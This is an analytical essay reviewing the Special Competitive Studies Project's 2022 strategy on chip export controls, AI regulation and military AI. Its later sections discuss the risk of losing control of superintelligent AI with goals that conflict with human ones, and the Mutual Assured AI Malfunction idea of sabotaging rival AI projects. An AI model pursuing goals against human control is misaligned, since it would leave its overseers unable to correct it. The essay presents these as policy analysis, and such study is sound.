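Intel shows that subsidies can't guarantee a healthy company. SCSP hoped that Intel might compete with TSMC and Samsung at the leading edge by 2025. Instead, Intel lost billions of dollars, and in August 2025 the government converted its remaining grants into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. The CHIPS Act, which was meant to help firms like Intel compete, is still in force in late 2026.

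### Blocking advanced chips

SCSP thought American and allied companies had made China's progress in chips possible. It wanted the United States and its allies to block China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to restrict the transfer of expertise and capital. Companies would have to show that a sale of cutting-edge chips wouldn't help the Chinese military or contribute to human rights abuses. SCSP recommended similarly reversing the burden of proof in other risky areas, an idea it took from a law that presumes goods from Xinjiang are made with forced labour.

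Four days after the report appeared, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke at SCSP's summit. He had addressed NSCAI's summit 14 months earlier, warning of rivals that dominate supply chains and use them for coercion (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2021). His 2022 speech, also published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, opened with congratulations on the report. Some of it was familiar, as CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag* observed at the time, but the passage on export controls announced a real change. Washington had used a "sliding scale" to try to stay a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

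Seeking the largest possible lead over China went further than NSCAI's two-generation target, because it made slowing China down a goal in itself. A fixed lead allows China to advance as long as the United States advances too, so American companies can sell it older products.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department issued its export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition* describes a ban on selling advanced chips and the equipment to make them to China, and limits on Americans who help Chinese companies develop chips. The controls also covered products made abroad with American technology, which mattered because most of the best chips come from Taiwanese factories that use American tools.

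The controls on chips, machines and expertise closely match what SCSP had asked for less than a month earlier. But the government had started restricting chip sales before SCSP published its report. On 26 August it told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its A100 and H100 AI chips to China, and SCSP's footnotes cite a news story about officials considering a broader crackdown on Chinese chipmakers.

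In his speech, Sullivan drew the lesson from the controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, which he said had shown that such measures could wear down an adversary as well as prevent it from acquiring technology. He didn't credit SCSP or NSCAI with the policy. The dates show that SCSP and the administration agreed, but not who persuaded whom, because SCSP's staff had spent the year talking to officials and ideas could have travelled in either direction before September.

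SCSP had also wanted allies to take part. The United States acted alone at first, but Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the most important chipmaking machines, introduced their own export controls in 2023.

### Tightening, then selling

The Biden administration tightened the rules in October 2023, after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that fell just outside them, and again in December 2024. In January 2025 it added worldwide limits on AI chip exports, which the Trump administration scrapped in May.

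Trump's own policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It reversed that decision in July and then agreed to let the sales proceed in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 percent, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for it case by case.

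The H200 was by then about a generation behind Nvidia's best chip, so this looks a lot like the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. The October 2022 framework remains in force in late 2026, and the January change did not affect its limits on chipmaking machines.

US dependence on China for rare earths helps to explain the reversal on the H20. SCSP had warned in its strategy that China controlled about 85 percent of rare earth processing and might cut off supplies, and it wanted the Pentagon to secure enough for major weapons programmes by 2025. China restricted exports of several rare earths in April 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, later linked the return of H20 sales to a deal over rare earth magnets.

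### Whether controls speed up China's chipmakers

Critics of the controls argue that they give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Before 2022 a Chinese AI company would normally buy from Nvidia, because its chips and software were better. Without that option, it buys from Huawei, which gains money, programmers who write software for its chips, and feedback from demanding customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent. He had an interest in saying so, but the critics' argument is plausible. Chinese engineers have also reportedly built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool needed for the most advanced chips, although it hadn't produced working chips by the end of 2025.

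The usual reply is that China was going to pursue self-sufficiency in chips anyway. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025) records a state chip fund of 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and another of 200 billion yuan in 2019, both well before the controls. It also cites an American government estimate that China put $150 billion into the industry over a decade. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington had agreed to allow, which they would hardly have done if self-sufficiency were only a response to American pressure.

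This shows that Beijing would have tried without the controls, but not that it would have succeeded as quickly. The second state fund was 44 percent larger than the first, and the third, which China set up in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, was 72 percent larger than the second. The bigger increase fits the claim that the controls increased China's effort, though one increase is weak evidence.

Huang's argument also applies much better to chips than to the machines that make them. A ban on chip sales creates customers for Huawei, but Huawei can supply them with fewer chips if the machines are banned too. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Someone could therefore accept Huang's argument in full and still want to keep the machines out of China.

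### Screening investment abroad

SCSP also wanted the government to review American investments in China's chip, aerospace and biotechnology industries and to block the harmful ones. It cited 58 deals since 2017 in which American investors, including venture capital firms and chip companies, had invested in Chinese chip businesses. Senators from both parties had already proposed outbound investment screening in 2021, and Sullivan said at the summit that the administration was working on an approach.

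Biden issued an executive order in August 2023, and the Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. They ban some investments in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and require investors to report others. They don't cover aerospace or biotechnology. SCSP described a process in which officials would review each deal in advance, but the rules instead require investors to work out for themselves whether a deal is legal and penalize them if they get it wrong.

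In December 2025, Congress wrote a version of the restrictions into the fiscal 2026 NDAA and added hypersonic technology and high-performance computing. A future president could have cancelled Biden's executive order without Congress, but will need Congress to repeal the law.

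## Rules for AI and its military use

Chapter 3 of the 2022 report covers how the United States should govern AI at home, which SCSP saw as part of the same contest with China as its techno-industrial strategy. China was developing an authoritarian model. The European Union was writing a broad AI law that SCSP thought might stifle innovation, partly because small companies couldn't afford to comply. SCSP warned that without an American alternative, much of the world might live under the Chinese or European approach by 2025.

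### Four principles

SCSP wanted to regulate AI by sector, because the risks depend on where people use it. It therefore preferred to use existing regulators rather than create a new AI agency. The Food and Drug Administration was already dealing with machine learning in medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration with software in aircraft. But many agencies would need more AI specialists, training and equipment.

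Under the other two principles, regulators would concentrate on uses of AI that could do major harm, such as widespread discrimination, because nobody can govern every use. For the rest, SCSP would rely more on voluntary standards, independent audits, journalism and conditions in government contracts. It acknowledged that such methods had traditionally not been enough where the risk of harm was high.

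This approach suits a product with one job much better than a general-purpose language model. The same model can advise a patient, draft a loan refusal and write malicious code. A health regulator can check a medical product built on it, but no sector's regulator is responsible for the model itself. SCSP made an exception for privacy, where it wanted a broad federal law because the collection and use of data cut across sectors. That reasoning also applies to general-purpose models. SCSP cited the economist Anton Korinek's 2021 proposal for a new agency to regulate advanced AI, but it thought a central regulator would be inefficient.

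### Six areas of public confidence

SCSP worried that public mistrust would slow the adoption of useful AI or lead to heavy-handed regulation. It named six areas in which the country needed broader agreement:

- Privacy, where it wanted a federal law, more research on technology that protects personal data, and a public debate about what privacy people can still expect.
- Facial recognition, which it wanted to restrict in particular uses but not ban, with different rules for companies, government agencies and the police.
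- Bias, where it wanted developers to study the society around a system as well as its data. Fixing a predictive policing system, for instance, also means changing how the police work.
- Recourse, so that people harmed by a high-risk system could find out why and appeal. American credit law already requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, whether or not they use AI.
- Foresight, including simulations of how AI systems and people might affect each other before anyone deploys the systems.
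- Disinformation on social media, where its proposals included digital literacy programmes, support for local news, labels showing where content came from and more transparent algorithms.

NSCAI had used similar language for a different purpose. A chapter of its final report on "justified confidence" in AI systems addressed whether soldiers, intelligence analysts and officials could rely on the government's own AI. The commissioners wanted research on making systems robust, much better testing, clear lines of accountability and a senior official for responsible AI in each national security department. Another chapter covered privacy and civil rights in national security work.

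SCSP extended the idea from the government's AI to everyone else's. This was more ambitious, because a president can order an agency to test its software but generally needs Congress to impose new duties on employers, lenders and social media companies. The six areas mostly left out NSCAI's technical questions, such as whether a system still works when an enemy tries to fool it. The remaining harms were discrimination, intrusive surveillance, unexplained decisions and disinformation, all of which people had already seen by 2022.

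### General AI before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 11 weeks after the report came out. In Chapter 7, the report's survey of important technologies, SCSP had noted that large AI models "continue to defy expectations". It put some of the report's questions to three language models: OpenAI's GPT-3, the open model BLOOM and one made by Anthropic. SCSP staff generated several answers to each question and printed the ones they thought best, along with one bad answer. The answer from Anthropic's model, which was trained on data from 2021, was that Russia was unlikely to invade Ukraine in 2022.

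SCSP warned that such models could be biased or present falsehoods as facts, and that governments would have to decide whether to regulate them to prevent misuse. It expected the models to improve at an accelerating rate. But Chapter 7 doesn't mention artificial general intelligence or people losing control of AI. The closest it comes is a proposal for research into AI systems that users could question about their decisions. This could help people supervise a powerful system, though SCSP proposed it to build trust and detect bias.

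The omission is odder because Schmidt and Bajraktari's preface takes the phrase "the most important century" from a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky. He was writing largely about advanced AI, including the danger that its goals might conflict with ours. Schmidt and Bajraktari used the phrase to illustrate the promise of technology.

Views at SCSP changed quickly after the 2022 report. In May 2023 Schmidt told a Wall Street Journal conference that AI posed an existential risk, by which he meant that it could harm or kill a great many people. That November SCSP and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published a framework to help regulators decide which uses of AI were highly consequential. The 2022 report had called for such a method but had not provided one. SCSP's 2024 follow-up report addressed general AI directly, though it focused mainly on the need for the United States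 to build it first.

Schmidt went further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It argues that a country close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals, because the country might either gain overwhelming power or lose control of the system. Rivals would therefore have good reason to stop the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. If every government expected this, none would bid for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

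They also wanted to keep advanced chips and the inner workings of powerful models away from terrorists, and to make more chips and drones at home. Domestic production is a familiar theme in SCSP's work, but the other proposals are far from the earlier concern about biased lenders. They also warned against a government crash programme like the Manhattan Project because they thought it would provoke China. That warning is hard to reconcile with SCSP's 2024 call to clear the way for general AI.

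Their deterrent depends on whether rivals can tell how close a project is to success and then disable it. Governments can see large data centres from space, but they could easily miss a breakthrough in software. They could also attack a project that was still years away.

### Federal policy by late 2026

As of late 2026, the United States has no general AI law and no dedicated AI regulator, which is broadly what SCSP recommended. President Biden departed from this approach in October 2023, when he ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, whatever sector the models were for. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

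Some later rules fit the four principles well. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove them and has the Federal Trade Commission enforce this, so an existing regulator polices one harmful use. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test and monitor AI that largely determines decisions about people's rights or safety, and to offer those people an appeal. That matches SCSP's ideas about high-consequence uses and recourse, but it applies only to the government's own AI, which NSCAI had already covered.

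Policy has followed SCSP's recommendations less closely where SCSP wanted the government to do more. SCSP had asked for stronger regulators, but in 2025 the administration tried to dismiss most of the staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose guidance on credit refusals SCSP had cited as its example of recourse. In July 2025 the White House told the government's standards institute to remove misinformation and diversity from its voluntary framework for AI risk. The government has also closed the State Department's Global Engagement Center and the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, both of which SCSP had listed among existing efforts against disinformation. Major privacy bills failed in 2022 and 2024.

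SCSP was ambivalent about state laws. It counted state agencies among the regulators to strengthen, but complained that the country relied on a "patchwork" of state and local laws. Trump took the second view in a December 2025 executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Overall, federal policy is much closer to SCSP's preference for few new rules than to its plan for capable regulators.

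### A military ready for AI by 2025

NSCAI wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025, meaning that service members would have basic digital skills and the computing, data and software to use AI in training, exercises and operations. It also wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development by then. The 2025 goal was to lay foundations, so the armed forces could have met it without fielding any particular weapon.

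The commissioners accepted autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, provided that a human commander or operator had authorised their use and the military had tested them properly. They opposed a global ban, arguing that countries hadn't agreed on what counted as an autonomous weapon, that nobody could reliably check compliance, and that Russia and China would probably break their promises. Compliance is hard to check because a drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who spoke for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called the final report "shocking and frightening" and warned that it could help these weapons spread.

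NSCAI saw a danger that autonomous weapons could start or escalate a war by accident. It wanted talks with Russia and China about this and research on ways to verify future arms control agreements. It also wanted the United States to pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and Russia and China to make the same pledge. The Biden administration made a similar pledge in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022.

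SCSP left both subjects out of its ten military recommendations. It said the recommendations did not address lethal autonomous weapons, though it thought the Pentagon had taken serious steps to field them responsibly. It added that any military use of new technology should follow the laws of war. This treatment is thin given how heavily SCSP's strategy relied on unmanned machines.

### Offset-X

An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an enemy's advantages, such as larger numbers. The United States had pursued three since 1950, beginning with nuclear weapons against the bigger Soviet army. Robert Work, who had launched the third at the Pentagon, was now an SCSP adviser. SCSP called its own version Offset-X because it expected to keep revising the strategy. It suggested Offset-X as the framework for the next National Defense Authorization Act.

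The strategy began with how China planned to win. According to SCSP, Chinese planners had studied the American reliance on guided weapons linked by networks of sensors and communications, and aimed to attack those links. If American forces couldn't see, talk to each other or get supplies, China could paralyse them without destroying every ship and plane. China also hoped to overtake the United States by being the first to build its way of fighting around AI.

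SCSP proposed having many more links, so that losing some of them would matter less. Small units would spread out, share information and attack from several directions, and could keep fighting if they lost contact with headquarters. Large numbers of cheap satellites could replace a few expensive ones. Cheap unmanned vehicles would scout, carry supplies and absorb enemy fire.

SCSP described two ways for people to work with these machines. In human-machine collaboration, software sorts through data and suggests options, and an officer makes the decision. In human-machine teaming, a few people give tasks to a large group of machines, which carry them out with varying degrees of independence. SCSP wanted the entire armed forces to use both daily by 2030, five years after NSCAI's deadline for readiness. It also wanted the military to update its software faster than its enemies, partly by letting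 front-line units write their own.

Some of this was already under way. The Marine Corps had begun reorganising into smaller, dispersed units in 2020, and the Pentagon had a plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. SCSP's proposal for shared data and computing came from NSCAI. Its less familiar ideas included ways to take over or confuse an enemy's autonomous systems, and war plans that accounted for how quickly factories could replace lost weapons. SCSP also wanted to help Chinese citizens get around censorship during a war, so that their government would have to worry about unrest at home.

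SCSP's evidence for the value of cheap drones came mainly from Ukraine and from the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. Both wars were fought on land over fairly short distances, whereas American forces would have to cross much of the Pacific to defend Taiwan. A small drone that works well from a trench may be of little use in defending Taiwan unless a ship or plane carries it most of the way. SCSP recognised that distance would strain American supplies, but it didn't explain how well the lessons about drones would apply to the Pacific.

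Offset-X could also make a crisis more dangerous. SCSP observed that when weapons can find and destroy anything that moves, each side is tempted to strike first. Making American forces harder to paralyse should reduce China's temptation. Disrupting China's command systems, another of the ten recommendations, could increase it, because Chinese leaders might fear losing control of their nuclear forces too.

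### The 2025 reassessment

Three years later, Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues (2025) revised the strategy for SCSP in *Offset-X Evolved*. They judged that the Pentagon seemed to recognise how war was changing but had made "uneven" progress in adapting, especially in building new technology into the design and operations of its forces. Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote the report's opening letter in September 2025, the year their commission had set as a deadline. They said that allied militaries were not ready for this new kind of war and that too much procurement money still went to existing types of equipment.

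The Pentagon's clearest step towards Offset-X was Replicator, a programme it announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Lyons and colleagues wanted to set aside at least 1 percent of the defence budget for innovation, keep factories ready to expand production, and create a single command to develop new ways of fighting and buy the technology for them. SCSP apparently thought these measures were still missing.

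Schmidt and Bajraktari also wrote that events had "validated" the main parts of the 2022 strategy, though SCSP was assessing its own idea. The war in Ukraine supports their emphasis on drones, software and rapid adaptation, but it can't show whether Offset-X would deter China.

The bigger change concerned the role of people. In 2022 SCSP had described people and machines as partners with different strengths. Schmidt and Bajraktari now expected "a war of machines" and wanted a largely automated system that could sense, decide and act faster than any human-run force. NSCAI had accepted autonomous weapons on the condition that a human authorised their use. If the system's main advantage is that people don't slow it down, commanders will be under pressure to authorise its use in advance and in very general terms.

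### Does racing make AI more dangerous?

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, had set out the main objection to this approach in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They argued that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing yet. A government that believes its rival is rushing ahead will rush too, and the rival will take this as proof that it was right to hurry. Both then have a reason to cut corners on safety, since testing would slow them down. Suspicion also makes it harder for them to cooperate on shared risks and raises the chance of conflict.

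SCSP wanted the United States to compete because it feared the consequences of losing. In its worst case, China would control the networks and platforms that other countries depend on, take Taiwan and cut off America's supply of advanced chips. Surveillance and censorship would spread with Chinese technology, and American allies would hesitate to oppose Beijing in a crisis. SCSP thought even part of this would leave the world much worse off. On this view, American restraint would do little good, because China would carry on anyway.

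In Chapter 3, SCSP also rejected the motto "move fast and break things" where real harm was possible, partly because a scandal could turn the public against AI. The risk of scandal is a good reason for caution about harms that people notice quickly, such as a biased hiring system, but it gives much less protection against dangers that appear only after a system has become very powerful. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's warning matters most for dangers of that kind.

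SCSP also wanted to keep the rivalry with China under control. It proposed that the two governments discuss the rules and red lines of the competition and use hotlines to prevent misunderstandings, while students and other citizens kept up their contacts. SCSP admitted that earlier talks had achieved little and that China had used them for political gain, but it pointed out that nuclear arms control had taken decades. It offered less on AI itself, proposing no joint work on safety or on testing dangerous systems. By 2025 SCSP's language had hardened, with Lyons and colleagues describing an "Era of Confrontation" instead of competition.

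Even so, the two countries have agreed on one limit. In November 2024, while American chip controls were in force, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. NSCAI had wanted this commitment from Beijing, but neither country has a way to check that the other is keeping it.
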